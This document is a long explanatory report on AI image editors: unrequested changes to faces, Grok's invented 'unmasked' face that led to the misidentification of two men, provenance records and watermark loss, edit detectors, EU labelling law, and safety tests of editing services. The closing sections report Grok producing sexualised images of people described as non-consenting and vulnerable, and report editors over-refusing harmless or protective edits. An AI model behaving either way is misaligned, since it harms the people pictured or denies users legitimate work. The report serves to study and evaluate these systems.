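The best measurements of altered features come from tests of editors that change them by mistake. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight editors, FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and a version of Qwen-Image-Edit, on 84 portraits, one for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age bands. Each editor applied 20 instructions to every portrait, such as presenting the person as a senior executive or a cleaner, which produced 5,040 pictures in total. None of the instructions mentioned race, skin tone or gender.

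Two AI models compared the edited pictures with the originals and detected lighter skin in 62 to 71 percent of outputs, depending on the editor. The rate was 72 to 75 percent for Indian and Black subjects, 54 percent for East Asian subjects and 44 percent for White subjects. The subject's apparent race changed in 14 percent of edits for Indian subjects and 1 percent for White subjects.

The difference between groups is better established than the amount of lightening. On a scale where 3 means no change in skin tone, the AI judges gave a sample of 500 pictures average scores of 3.46 to 3.64. Human raters gave the same pictures 3.18 to 3.22, or about a third as much lightening, though they also found significant differences between racial groups. The rate of 44 percent for White subjects suggests that some of the effect is general brightening, perhaps because the editors put executives and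 models under flattering light. The test used only 12 portraits per group, so its percentages don't estimate how often lightening happens to users. Seo and colleagues acknowledge this, and they don't claim to know the cause.

Commercial editors also make unrequested changes. Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026), in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, tested six editors, including Google's first Nano Banana, on about 1,060 celebrity photographs and evaluated roughly a million images. Each editing session had four instructions in a row, to change hair, add glasses or a hat, or turn the head. The researchers measured how far the face moved away from reference photographs of the same celebrity:

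$$\text{Drop} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} \frac{F_0 - F_k}{F_0} \times 100\%$$

Here $F_0$ is the similarity score of the original photograph and $F_k$ is the score after edit *k*. If the score starts at 0.90 and falls to 0.81, 0.72, 0.63 and 0.54, the losses are 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent, and the drop is their average, 25 percent. Most editors had drops between 22 and 33 percent. Turning the head usually lowered the score the most, because the model has to make up the side of the face that the camera didn't record.

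The researchers also counted unrequested changes and found about 25 per 100 instructions. For example, several editors straightened people's hair when asked for a bob cut. Qwen's editor often added a toothbrush when asked for a "toothbrush mustache", but the counting method could not record this error. Editors generally made the most unrequested changes to pictures of dark-skinned men. In hair edits, Nano Banana made 32 per 100 instructions for this group, compared with 15 for dark-skinned women, the next worst group. Editors also tended to make more unrequested changes to older faces.

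These gaps are large but come from small samples. The photographs with skin-tone labels included 16 dark-skinned men, and the age comparison in the same collection relied on eight older people. An AI model counted the unrequested changes and agreed with human annotators about 80 percent of the time, so some of the changes it counted are presumably errors. Two of the eight attributes it tracked were types of facial hair, which may also have raised the count for men.

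Such errors are a problem for the subject because the edited picture looks fine. A man who asks for a professional headshot and gets one with lighter skin may notice and object, but an employer who sees only the headshot can't tell that his skin tone was changed. If a colleague made the edit for the company website, perhaps nobody involved will compare it with the original. No one intended the change, but the man's agreement to a headshot did not cover it.

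Seo and colleagues tried to prevent the errors by adding a description of the subject's visible features to each instruction. With FLUX.2-dev, this lowered the race-change score by 1.48 points on a five-point scale for Black subjects and by 0.06 for White subjects. It also made the editor less likely to carry out the request, lowering the score for doing so by 0.43 points. This fix puts the work on the people the editor already works worst for, and Seo and colleagues argue that developers should be responsible for preserving appearance.

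### Faces the camera never recorded

On 7 January 2026, a masked immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. Users on X asked Grok to "unmask" the agent in a still from an eyewitness video, and it returned a picture of a man without a mask. Brumfiel (2026), in *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent*, reports that the picture began to circulate that evening with a name. By the next morning, people were sending angry messages to at least two men with that name who had no connection to the shooting.

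One of the two men wrongly named as the agent owned a gun shop in Missouri. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that he told PolitiFact he had never been to Minnesota. He also told a local paper that he had "20 inches of hair". The other man was the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, which suspected a coordinated disinformation campaign. News organisations later identified the agent as somebody else. Nobody knows where the name came from, so the picture was not solely to blame, but it added a face to a baseless rumour.

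The request was impossible to fulfil because the photograph didn't record the covered nose and mouth, and many faces fit the same pair of eyes. The editor can only invent plausible features, and another attempt may produce a different man. Hany Farid, who studies digital images at Berkeley, told Brumfiel that AI enhancement tends to hallucinate facial details, so a clear picture may be useless for identifying anyone.

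This operation also harms different people than the other two do. The masked agent lost little, because the invented face was not his. The harm fell on people who were not in the photograph, and no editing system could have identified them in advance to ask for their consent. Anyone who resembles an invented face is at the same risk.

A request to sharpen a picture can also change who a person appears to be, even though it doesn't sound like a request for a new face. Ren and colleagues blurred, shrank or darkened clean photographs so they could compare each restored face with the true one. The more severe the damage, the less the restored faces resembled the originals. According to *LAFR* (2025), a paper on restoring faces, a result can look clean and still show an unrelated person. A real blurred photograph usually has no clean version that would reveal the mistake.

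Errors elsewhere in a picture are often easier to see than a wrong face, because a well-drawn face that belongs to nobody has no visible fault. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) examined an AI-enhanced still from a genuine video of Pretti's shooting. The enhancement had removed one agent's head and merged a leg with a gun on the ground, errors that careful viewers could notice.

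### A filter, a caricature and a stranger's face

A flattering filter alters features by definition. It might smooth the skin and slim the nose while everyone still recognises the subject, and the nose surgery figures suggest that a face-recognition score would barely change. Few people think a woman wrongs anyone by using such a filter on her own holiday pictures. Whether it is objectionable depends on who applies it and what viewers use the picture for. Slimming her nose is more serious in a passport photograph, and it is insulting if a colleague does it uninvited to her staff portrait. A filter that also lightens skin repeats the error that Seo and colleagues measured, except that the user may have chosen the change.

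The phrase "passes as the subject" covers both being recognisable and being believable, but a caricature only needs to be recognisable. A drawing with an enormous chin can be instantly recognisable, but nobody takes it as evidence of what the chin looks like. An edit that alters someone's features has to be believable as well. The White House blurred this distinction when it answered criticism of the arrest picture by saying that the "memes will continue". In *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’* (Huamani, 2026), David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell, said that the picture's purpose was much more ambiguous than that of the administration's earlier cartoons. A Republican consultant who praised the White House's social media work said that people who are always online would recognise a meme, but that someone's grandparents might not, because it looks real. This weakens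 the White House's defence, because a caricature works only if its audience can see that it is one.

In the last case, the subject requests an edit and gets back someone else's face. *PRIVATEEDIT* (2026) tested a commercial GPT editor and found an average similarity of only 0.389 between the faces before and after editing. A user who gets such a result for a profile picture can discard it as useless. The editor invented a face even though the original showed hers clearly, so if she posts the picture anyway, she may be using a real stranger's likeness without knowing it. If a harasser gets the same result from her photograph, it protects her less than one might expect from the low similarity, because he can put her name in the caption.

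## What happens to a photograph's provenance when it is edited

Suppose a picture of a councillor laughing beside a flooded street circulates in a town before an election. The picture's provenance is where the file came from and what anyone has done to it. Its authenticity is whether the councillor really laughed there. If no record came with the file, a voter can only rely on detection, which means trying to judge from the pixels whether a machine made or changed the picture.

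A photograph's provenance, its authenticity and whether a generative model processed it are separate questions. An untouched photograph of a staged scene, signed by the camera, has perfect provenance but misrepresents what happened. A picture can still be entirely authentic after an AI editor has used a generative model to remove a scratch from it. Detection gives, at best, a probability that a model was involved.

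The main standard for provenance comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Under the principles in its technical specification, *Content Credentials*, the standard should establish only whether the statements about a file's history belong to the file, are correctly formed and are free from tampering. It should not judge whether that history is "good" or "bad", and it does not cover authenticity, despite the group's name.

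### Why one label does not fit both kinds of picture

A label such as "Made with AI" suits an invented picture, but on an edited photograph it doesn't show viewers which parts are real. In the councillor's picture, the street, the water and the woman are real, and only the laugh is false. Voters who take the label to mean "fake" will doubt a real flood, while those who take it to mean "touched up" will believe the laugh is real. Dishonest people can also exploit the first mistake. If a newspaper uses AI to sharpen a genuine photograph of an official taking a bribe, he can cite the label to claim that the photograph is fake.

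Looking harder doesn't reliably make up for this. *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (2026), a study of how people miss AI edits, separates noticing an edit, which depends on the size of the edited area, from judging it to be fake, which depends on how plausible the result is. A changed facial expression is a small and usually plausible edit, so viewers are likely to fail at both. The study therefore warns platforms that label pictures against treating detectability as a single quantity.

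### How a signed record describes an edit

Software that supports the C2PA standard attaches statements to a file, such as which device took the picture and how a program later changed it. It also computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the statements and the hash together with a private key. Anyone can then check that the holder of that key made those statements about exactly this file. The statements, hash and signature together are called a content credential.

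*Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content*, a July 2026 white paper from C2PA, explains how the provenance record of an edited picture should differ from that of a generated one.

| Part of the record | Generated image | Edited photograph |
|---|---|---|
| First action | "Created" | "Opened", with a pointer to the source photograph as the parent |
| Later actions | None needed | "Edited", "enhanced" or similar, with the time and the tool |
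| Type of source | Output of a trained model | Often a composite that includes a model's work |
| Area changed | Not applicable | A rectangle or other shape, if the tool can supply one |

The standard therefore records whether a picture was made from words or by changing an existing picture, but a platform has to read more than one field to tell. In one of the white paper's examples, the step in which AI enhances an existing file has the same code for its source as a wholly generated image. Only the "opened" action and its parent show that a file already existed, so a platform that reads the code alone would give both pictures the same label.

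The field for the changed area comes closest to what a viewer of the councillor's picture needs. In the white paper's example, someone uses AI to remove a tree, and the record includes a rectangle of 415 by 390 pixels that a display program could outline. On a 12-megapixel photograph, that is a little over 1 percent of the picture. But tools that do not work within clear regions can omit the field without making the record invalid. Instruction-driven editors redraw the whole frame, so they have no obvious rectangle to record. A developer could compare the source with the output, but would have to decide which of thousands of tiny differences count as changes.

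The record can also include the editing instruction. A voter would learn more from "Make her laugh" than from any rectangle marking the edited area. But C2PA warns that prompts may contain personal information and that developers should make sure they have the author's consent before embedding a prompt. Here the author is the person who faked the laugh, so he has good reason to refuse.

### From the camera to the feed

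Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of the councillor, who isn't smiling, with a camera that supports the C2PA standard. The camera signs the file. When the picture desk crops it, the newsroom's software writes a second record that points to the camera's file as the parent. At this point a reader with the right software can trace the published picture back to the camera. C2PA's guidance for developers uses a very similar case.

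A reader then downloads the picture and asks an AI editor to show the councillor laughing. If the editor keeps the old record and adds to it, a viewer can still see that a camera took the source photograph and that an AI tool changed it. If the newspaper's website had already dropped the record, the editor can only record that the source's provenance is unknown. The viewer can then confirm the AI edit, but not that the editor started with a real photograph. If the editor writes no record, the edited file has no history.

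The edited photograph can easily lose its metadata when the forger posts it on a social network and other users share screenshots. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, format changes, resizing and screenshots as ways this happens. OpenAI therefore added SynthID, Google DeepMind's invisible watermark, to its images in May 2026. A watermark is part of the pixels, so it can survive a screenshot, but it holds much less information than a signed record.

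| Step | What travels with the picture | What a viewer can still check |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Signed record of the capture | That nobody has changed the file since |
| Newsroom crop | New record, with the original as parent | Which original the newspaper cropped |
| AI editor that extends the record | Source, AI edit and usually a watermark | That AI changed a camera photograph, and perhaps where |
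| AI editor that writes nothing | Nothing | Nothing in the file |
| Upload that strips metadata | A watermark, if the editor added one | That a particular company's tool handled the picture |
| Screenshot | The watermark, if it survives | The same, with less certainty |

Platforms differ in which AI-generated images they recognise. *AI disclosure on social media*, by the news industry standards body IPTC, describes a March 2026 study by Indicator in which Instagram recognised some images from Meta AI as AI-generated, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Meta owns both Instagram and Meta AI. According to *Content Credentials (C2PA)*, by the marketing firm Make Influence, most large platforms use the signed metadata to apply their own label and then remove the metadata from the file. Viewers would then have to trust the platform's label.

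A voter could instead save the picture and give it to OpenAI's public checker, which OpenAI says looks for signals that its tools "processed" a file. A positive result would confirm that the picture had passed through ChatGPT or another OpenAI product, but it wouldn't show whether the laugh or the brightness had changed. If the checker finds no signal, OpenAI draws no conclusion, because the signal may have been lost.

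Viewers can also check an edited photograph against its original, which a generated image doesn't have. Someone who finds the original in a newspaper, for example, can compare the two faces. The government had already published the unaltered version of the arrest photograph discussed earlier. This comparison doesn't require a signed record, though a record would show which version came first. Viewers can't make this comparison if the original is in a private album or the forger has the only copy.

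### The watermark that was already in the photograph

SynthID marks an editor's output. The source photograph may already have an invisible watermark, perhaps a message that a picture agency hid in it to show its origin. An encoder embeds the message by making faint changes across the pixels, and a decoder reads it back. Designers build these watermarks to survive compression, noise and resizing.

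Watermarks are harder to preserve under diffusion editing because the editor redraws the picture as well as degrading it. *Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) explains that the denoiser has learned to remove unnatural residue, which includes the watermark, even when the user does not intend to remove it. *On the Information-Theoretic Fragility of Robust Watermarking under Diffusion Editing* (2025) likewise describes the editor as a filter that keeps what matters to the visible scene and discards faint, unfamiliar patterns. Invisible watermarks are vulnerable to this because they have to be faint enough that people cannot see them.

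*Diffusion-Based Image Editing* (2025) puts the limit mathematically. Call the hidden message *M* and the edited picture *Y*. The paper proves that an ideal regeneration can reach

$$I(M; Y) = 0$$

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. At zero, a decoder that examines the edited picture can do no better than guess. Real editors are not ideal, but the paper's experiments often brought decoding rates down to between 0 and 5 percent with little visible change. Those rates presumably count whole messages, because guessing each bit would already get about half of the bits right. *Vanishing Watermarks* (2026) also reports a dramatic drop in decoding accuracy after diffusion editing for three leading systems, StegaStamp, TrustMark and VINE.

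Both of these papers include attacks designed to destroy a watermark, so their worst figures overstate the damage from an edit that isn't meant to remove one. They also don't show how well SynthID would survive editing, and OpenAI's *C2PA in ChatGPT Images* describes it only as a signal that may persist through some edits. Unintended losses are still to be expected, because, as described earlier, merely encoding a picture into Qwen-Image's latent and decoding it again shifts pixels by around 5 brightness levels, which may be as large as the watermark itself.

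An edit can therefore replace the agency's watermark with the editing company's, so a checker can identify the last tool used on the picture but not the agency it came from. A text-to-image model has no source photograph, so it has no such mark to erase. An editing company could reduce the damage by checking each upload for known watermarks and copying what it finds into the signed record.

### Finding an edit from the pixels alone

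Researchers often score detectors by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen edited picture a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen unedited one. On a scale of 100, a perfect detector scores 100 and random guessing scores 50.

Many detectors were trained on wholly generated images. *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (2025) tested such detectors on inpainted pictures. The detectors did well when the filled region covered more than half of the picture and poorly when it covered less than a fifth. The councillor's mouth covers far less than a fifth. An instruction-driven editor redraws the whole picture, which might leave more traces, but the study's conclusions on this point are hard to reconcile, because full regeneration is listed both among the cases that detectors handle well and among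 those where their performance falls.

High scores can also mislead, because a detector may be responding to something other than the edit. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) trained detectors on ordinary inpainted pictures, and two of them identified more than 97 percent correctly. Ordinary inpainting passes the whole picture through a VAE, which leaves a faint trace everywhere. The researchers then restored the original pixels outside the filled region, leaving all of the invented content in place, and the best of these detectors got only 60 percent right. Detectors trained on the restored pictures did better on the kind they had not been trained on, and one got about 75 percent of the ordinary inpainted pictures right.

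*Seeing the Edit* (November 2026) is the most relevant experiment for instruction-driven editing. It trained detectors on edits by Google's Nano Banana, then compared Nano Banana's edits of 390 photographs with the edits Qwen-Image-Edit made from the same instructions.

| Edits tested | AUC of the trained detectors |
|---|---|
| Nano Banana, the editor used in training | 93–100 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit, with the same photographs and instructions | 41–70 |
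| 18 other editors taken together, 4,893 edits | 45–60 |

A score of 41 means that the detector tended to rate the untouched photograph as more suspicious than the edited one. At their normal settings, the detectors flagged between 2 and 43 percent of the 390 Qwen edits. They performed much better on new kinds of edit by Nano Banana. When the detectors had to mark the changed area, the overlap with the true area fell by only 3.5 to 7 percentage points.

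The detectors had learned to recognise Nano Banana's output rather than editing in general. *Seeing the Edit* supports this with a control test in which both detectors tested flagged pictures containing none of the edit more easily than pictures containing all of it. General-purpose multimodal models with no special training did no better on these photographs, scoring between 50 and 56. They reached 66 on a set of older DALL·E 2 edits, which the researchers attribute to more visible flaws.

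Other work tries to show where a picture was edited. *Frozen DINO Localizes Image Edits Without a Localizer* (2026) uses an existing vision model that represents each small patch of a picture as a list of numbers. The method disturbs the picture slightly and measures how far each list shifts, which differs between edited and unedited patches. It scored 90.3 on a standard set of partly repainted photographs, compared with 91.2 for a system trained for the task. This would help viewers see which part of a picture was altered. But in that set only part of each picture is meant to be synthetic, and the contrast between patches may be weaker when an editor has redrawn the whole frame.

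A fair test of a detector also has to include the untouched photograph, since a detector that flags everything catches every edit. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026), which collects fabrications circulating online, pairs edits with their originals and checks whether the same detector flags the edit and accepts the original. When the scene itself looks plausible, a visible watermark or caption may often be the better clue, and the benchmark also tests whether models can use it to recognise a fabrication.

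### What EU law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has imposed two duties relevant to photographs. A provider, such as the company behind an editor, must give the output a machine-readable mark and make it detectable as generated or manipulated. A deployer, meaning a business or other organisation that uses the editor professionally, must visibly disclose a deepfake. Editors on the market before August had until 2 December to comply with the marking duty, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. Fines for breaking the transparency rules can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

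Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which had more than 180 signatories by early August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The law firm Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) reports that the code requires at least two layers of marking where necessary, because no single technique is good enough. Signatories must also, where feasible, keep metadata marks that they find on an input (IPTC, 2026). By 2 February 2027, they must make their detection tools work together so that fact-checkers don't have to try each company's tool in turn.

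However, the code only encourages signatories to record a fuller history. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say providers need not keep a full chain of origin and modifications. The legal minimum for an edited photograph is therefore the yes-or-no mark, which suits generated images better.

#### The exemption for standard editing

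The marking duty does not apply when an AI system only assists with standard editing, or does not substantially alter the input or its meaning. Under the non-binding guidelines, the exemption depends on whether the change affects the content's "meaning, style or intent".

| Edit | Provider's machine-readable mark | Professional user's visible label |
|---|---|---|
| Brightened photograph | Exempt, unless the change is extreme enough to alter the meaning | Not normally |
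| Removed bystander | Required if the removal changes the meaning | Often not for a passer-by, more likely in a news photograph |
| Changed facial expression | Probably required if it changes the meaning | Probably required if the result looks real and misleads |

The guidelines specifically exempt lightening a picture but require a mark when a person's skin colour is altered. Seo and colleagues found in tests that editors often lighten skin without being asked, so a request to brighten a portrait could count as standard editing yet produce a change that requires a mark. The provider would have to compare the faces before and after to notice.

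Removing a bystander is a harder case because the picture may not show why he matters. The same instruction, "remove the man on the left", could remove a tourist from a beach, which changes nothing important, or a lobbyist whom a minister denies meeting, which erases evidence that they met. The two duties also differ here. The guidelines suggest that removing a passer-by from the background may be too minor to create a deepfake, but warn that substantial changes to the background of journalistic images may mislead people.

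The examples in the guidelines do not mention facial expressions, but they require a mark for "substantial facial modification". Because the test concerns meaning rather than the number of pixels changed, even moving the corners of a mouth can be substantial, although a provider could argue otherwise. The false tears in the arrest photograph would surely require a mark. Opening one guest's eyes in a wedding picture is more like the cosmetic adjustments that the guidelines treat as minor, and adding a faint smile to a staff portrait falls somewhere between the two.

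Whether an edit changes a photograph's meaning is the right test, but software cannot reliably apply it using only the photograph and the user's instruction. A cautious provider can protect itself by marking every output, but the mark then appears on both a brightened holiday picture and a portrait with false tears added, and viewers may learn to ignore it. The boundary for what counts as a substantive change has also already moved. An earlier draft of the guidelines included colourising a black-and-white picture, according to the law firm Covington, but the final version exempts it.

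#### Who falls outside the duties

As with the ban on intimate image systems, private users do not count as deployers under the AI Act, so someone who posts a deepfake on social media for personal reasons need not label it visibly, though this may be where a private person most needs the label. The provider of the editing tool must still mark the file, but the Act encourages, and does not require, platforms that only distribute the picture to preserve that mark. The largest platforms have separate duties under the Digital Services Act, which may include prominent labels. A teenager's edited photograph of a classmate could therefore reach the classmate's friends with no visible sign of AI, without the teenager or the platform breaching Article 50.

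The transparency duties apply to an open-weight editor released as a complete AI system, even if it is free and open source, but not to an open model released only as a component for others to build on. The guidelines still encourage the developer of such a model to include marking.

### Whether signed records will be enough

Supporters of signed records can argue that nobody needs to catch every fake. A newspaper, court or insurer only has to ask for the record and be more cautious about files that lack one. This puts the work on people who want their pictures to be believed, and they have good reason to preserve the evidence. Signatures also stay valid when new editing tools come out, while detectors may miss edits made with those tools.

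The standard is also spreading. C2PA had over 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID*, and C2PA (2026) announced in July that TikTok had joined its steering committee. If cameras, editors and platforms all kept the provenance record, the voter could see the unsmiling original listed as the laughing picture's parent.

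The think tank RAND argued in June 2026, in an analysis that Make Influence summarises, that the standard works only if it is followed at every step from capture to display. RAND considers this unrealistic as long as most platforms recompress uploads. As The Next Web points out, the standard also has no effect on tools whose makers ignore it, and a forger can choose one of those.

It is reasonable for a newspaper to treat unsigned files with caution, but much less reasonable for everyone else. Most existing photographs have no signed record, so its absence is weak evidence of anything. If courts or the public began to disbelieve unsigned pictures, they would also disbelieve genuine ones taken by witnesses with old phones. The person in a photograph is also in a weaker position than a publisher, because the signed original, if there is one, usually belongs to whoever took the picture.

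Signed records therefore seem adequate for professionals who need to show that a picture is genuine, but not for a private person whose photograph a stranger edits and posts. Even a perfect record would address only deception. If someone uses an editor to make a colleague appear nude, a signed statement that AI made the picture does not mean she consented, and the European Commission makes clear that a label does not affect whether the content is legal.

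## What editing systems refuse and what they let through

Records and labels help only after someone has made the picture. The company that runs an editor can also refuse to make it, and outsiders can test how often it does. EditSafetyBench, a test that Yang and colleagues published in November 2026, measures this using plainly worded requests rather than ones designed to trick the systems.

### A test built on nine instructions

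The images come from UnsafeBench, a collection of pictures labelled safe or unsafe in 11 categories, including violence, hate, politics and sexual content. Yang and colleagues scored the pictures with OpenAI's moderation tool, then chose the 30 lowest-scoring safe images and the 30 highest-scoring unsafe images in each category, for a total of 660. A safe image can still be close to its category's theme, as a picture of a toy gun might be in the violence category.

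They then wrote nine instructions and applied each to every image, making 5,940 pairs. Three instructions are neutral, such as adjusting the brightness. Three reduce risk, for example by blurring private or identifying details. The last three have harmful intent, and the paper describes them only in general terms, as making unsafe content prominent, adding unsafe elements and making unsafe content persuasive. None of the nine refers to anything specific in a picture, so the wording is identical for safe and unsafe images, and any difference in how a system responds to the two groups must come from the images.

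The researchers sent all the pairs to three commercial services: Google's gemini-2.5-flash-image (the first Nano Banana), OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini and Alibaba's qwen-image-edit-plus-2025-12-15. They also ran the same pairs through Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, the open model behind Alibaba's service, on their own computers.

The results may not hold for current products, because newer versions of these editors exist. Google released Gemini 3.1 Flash Image in February 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026), and OpenAI released Images 2.6 in November. The mini model was also a cheap version of OpenAI's 2025 generator.

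The table gives the percentage of requests that each commercial service allowed. Each row covers 990 requests per service.

| Image | Instruction | Gemini | GPT Image | Qwen, hosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Neutral | 89.4 | 93.2 | 98.5 |
| Safe | Risk-reducing | 88.8 | 92.8 | 98.5 |
| Safe | Harmful intent | 13.1 | 18.5 | 97.9 |
| Unsafe | Neutral | 75.8 | 77.6 | 88.0 |
| Unsafe | Risk-reducing | 79.8 | 79.5 | 89.0 |
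| Unsafe | Harmful intent | 12.7 | 18.3 | 87.7 |

Yang and colleagues summarise these rows in three measures, all of which count a request as blocked if the system refused it or kept returning an error.

- *Unsafe Intent Refusal* is the share of harmful instructions that a system blocked, on any image. Higher is better.
- *Unsafe Neutral Refusal* is the share of neutral instructions that it blocked on unsafe images. The researchers treat higher as better here too.
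- *Safe Over-Refusal* is the share of harmless requests that it blocked. It covers neutral edits of safe images and risk-reducing edits of all images, and lower is better.

Gemini's over-refusal score can be rebuilt from the table. The three relevant rows show that it allowed 89.4, 88.8 and 79.8 percent of requests, so it blocked the rest. The rows are equally large, so a plain average gives the score:

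$$\frac{(100 - 89.4) + (100 - 88.8) + (100 - 79.8)}{3} = \frac{10.6 + 11.2 + 20.2}{3} = 14.0$$

| Measure | Gemini | GPT Image | Qwen, hosted | Qwen, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe Intent Refusal | 87.1 | 81.6 | 7.2 | 0 |
| Unsafe Neutral Refusal | 24.2 | 22.4 | 12.0 | 0 |
| Safe Over-Refusal | 14.0 | 11.5 | 4.7 | 0 |

The largest number in the calculation, 20.2, comes from requests to make an unsafe picture less harmful. GPT Image blocked about the same share of these requests, 20.5 percent. A person who wants to hide a victim's face in a violent photograph before passing it on could therefore be refused, just like someone who wants to make the photograph more harmful.

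### The wording decides most cases

Gemini and GPT Image blocked more than four fifths of the harmful instructions but fewer than a quarter of the neutral edits on unsafe images. When an instruction was harmful, the image made almost no difference. GPT Image allowed 18.5 percent of harmful instructions on safe images and 18.3 percent on unsafe ones. When the instruction was neutral, the two services allowed 14 to 16 percentage points fewer edits on unsafe images than on safe ones.

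This supports the earlier argument that editing needs its own safeguards. But it's debatable whether a system should refuse to brighten a violent photograph. The violence is already in the picture, and a newspaper might have a good reason to make the picture clearer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they still count blocking the edit as a success because a better-looking copy could help the material spread. Someone who disagreed would count the 24.2 percent as further over-refusal.

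The researchers also argue that the systems fail to act on the greater risk. OpenAI's moderation tool gave unsafe images with neutral instructions an average score of 0.195, compared with 0.113 for safe images with harmful instructions, yet Gemini and GPT Image blocked far more of the second group. But the researchers had used the same tool to pick the unsafe images with the highest scores, which partly explains the high average for those pairs and weakens the argument.

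The figures for harmful intent depend on only three instructions, and three others could have produced quite a different average. GPT Image blocked every request to add unsafe elements but allowed 33 percent of requests to make unsafe content prominent, and its overall average implies that it allowed about 22 percent of the third kind. The moderation tool had given the first two instructions the same score, so Yang and colleagues suspect that particular words trigger a refusal.

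EditSafetyBench records whether a system returned an image, but no one judged what the images showed. The benchmark therefore counts a request as allowed even if the editor ignored the harmful part of the instruction and returned a harmless picture.

### Why sexual images are different

Sexual content was the main exception to the pattern that an instruction's wording determines whether a system allows the edit. Yang and colleagues combine all nine instructions in their results for each category, so a system that blocked only the three harmful ones would allow 67 percent of requests. On unsafe sexual images, Gemini allowed 24.4 percent and GPT Image 14.8 percent. Each figure covers 270 requests, of which 180 had neutral or risk-reducing instructions. GPT Image allowed 40 requests in total, so it must have blocked at least 140 of those 180. Gemini allowed 66, so it must have blocked at least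 114.

Hateful images had no such effect on GPT Image, which allowed 68.1 percent of requests on unsafe ones and 65.9 percent on safe ones. GPT Image allowed 70.4 percent of requests on unsafe political images, while Gemini allowed only 34.8 percent. This is odd, because the researchers' survey of company policies found that OpenAI explicitly prohibited political content of this kind and that Google's policy did not address it.

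Yang and colleagues think sexual images stand out because developers have been building nudity detectors for over a decade. Hate and politics depend more on context. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports results that fit this explanation. On images from the same UnsafeBench collection, an older filter made for Stable Diffusion scored 78.5 out of 100 at recognising unsafe sexual content, while the best of the models compared scored only 50.6 on hateful content. Systems also react to nudity reliably enough that some methods for protecting photographs try to trigger that reaction.

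A detector that reacts to sexual source photographs gives little protection against the abuse on X, which started from ordinary pictures of clothed people. A system has to catch such requests from the instruction or the finished picture. EditSafetyBench doesn't show how often systems catch requests to undress someone, because its harmful instructions are general enough to fit any picture.

Gemini and GPT Image treated pictures made by people much like AI-generated ones. Their allow rates for the two groups differed by less than 2 percentage points. This is only indirect evidence, because pictures made by people need not show a real person, but it shows no sign of extra care where a real subject might be at risk.

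### One model with and without a server

The local copy of Qwen carried out all 5,940 requests. Alibaba's hosted version blocked 6.8 percent of them without ever giving a written refusal. The blocked requests kept returning a 404 error through three retries, and the researchers concluded that a basic filter was probably responsible.

The hosted version of Qwen seems to block edits based more on the uploaded picture than on the instruction. On unsafe images, changing a neutral instruction to a harmful one raised its block rate only from 12.0 to 12.3 percent. Changing the picture from safe to unsafe, with the instruction still neutral, raised it from 1.5 to 12.0 percent. Sexual pictures accounted for nearly half of the blocks on unsafe images, so the filter looks more like a nudity detector. The paper describes Qwen as a weaker case of the pattern in Gemini and GPT Image, in which the text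 matters most, but these figures from its own table suggest the opposite.

Running the model without the filter is not very difficult or expensive. Yang and colleagues used two data-centre graphics processors, which few people own but anyone can rent. Each edit took 17 seconds and cost about 1.4 cents at their estimate of the rental price. Refusals by hosted services can stop casual misuse, but someone with a little technical skill can run the model themselves.

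### Telling the system that nobody agreed

A benchmark made of images and instructions can't test whether a system respects the wishes of the person pictured unless the instructions state them. Reuters included this information when it tested Grok after X announced its new limits in January 2026.

Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes the test, in which nine reporters gave Grok a series of requests. According to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*, six men and three women in the United States and Britain uploaded photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed. They asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, and for each, they invented a story in which the person shown was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not consented. They did not ask for full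 nudity or sexual acts.

In the first round, from 14 to 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 requests. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had told it that the subject was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said the pictures would be used to degrade the person. Grok continued to make images after one reporter told it that the colleague in the photograph had been abused as a child, and even after the reporter said that the colleague had seen the pictures and was crying.

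Reuters ran a second round on 27 and 28 January, and Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests, or 67 percent, down from 82 percent in the first round. Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything, and with so few requests the difference could easily be chance.

Of the 24 requests that did not produce a sexualised image, only seven led to a message calling the request inappropriate. In other cases, Grok did not respond, gave a general error message or returned pictures of different people who seemed to be AI-generated. It's hard to tell from these responses whether a safeguard worked or the system failed.

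The reporters also tried identical or nearly identical requests on OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three refused every time, usually with a warning about non-consensual content. Grok's behaviour was a choice about design or policy, since competitors with similar technology had already avoided it.

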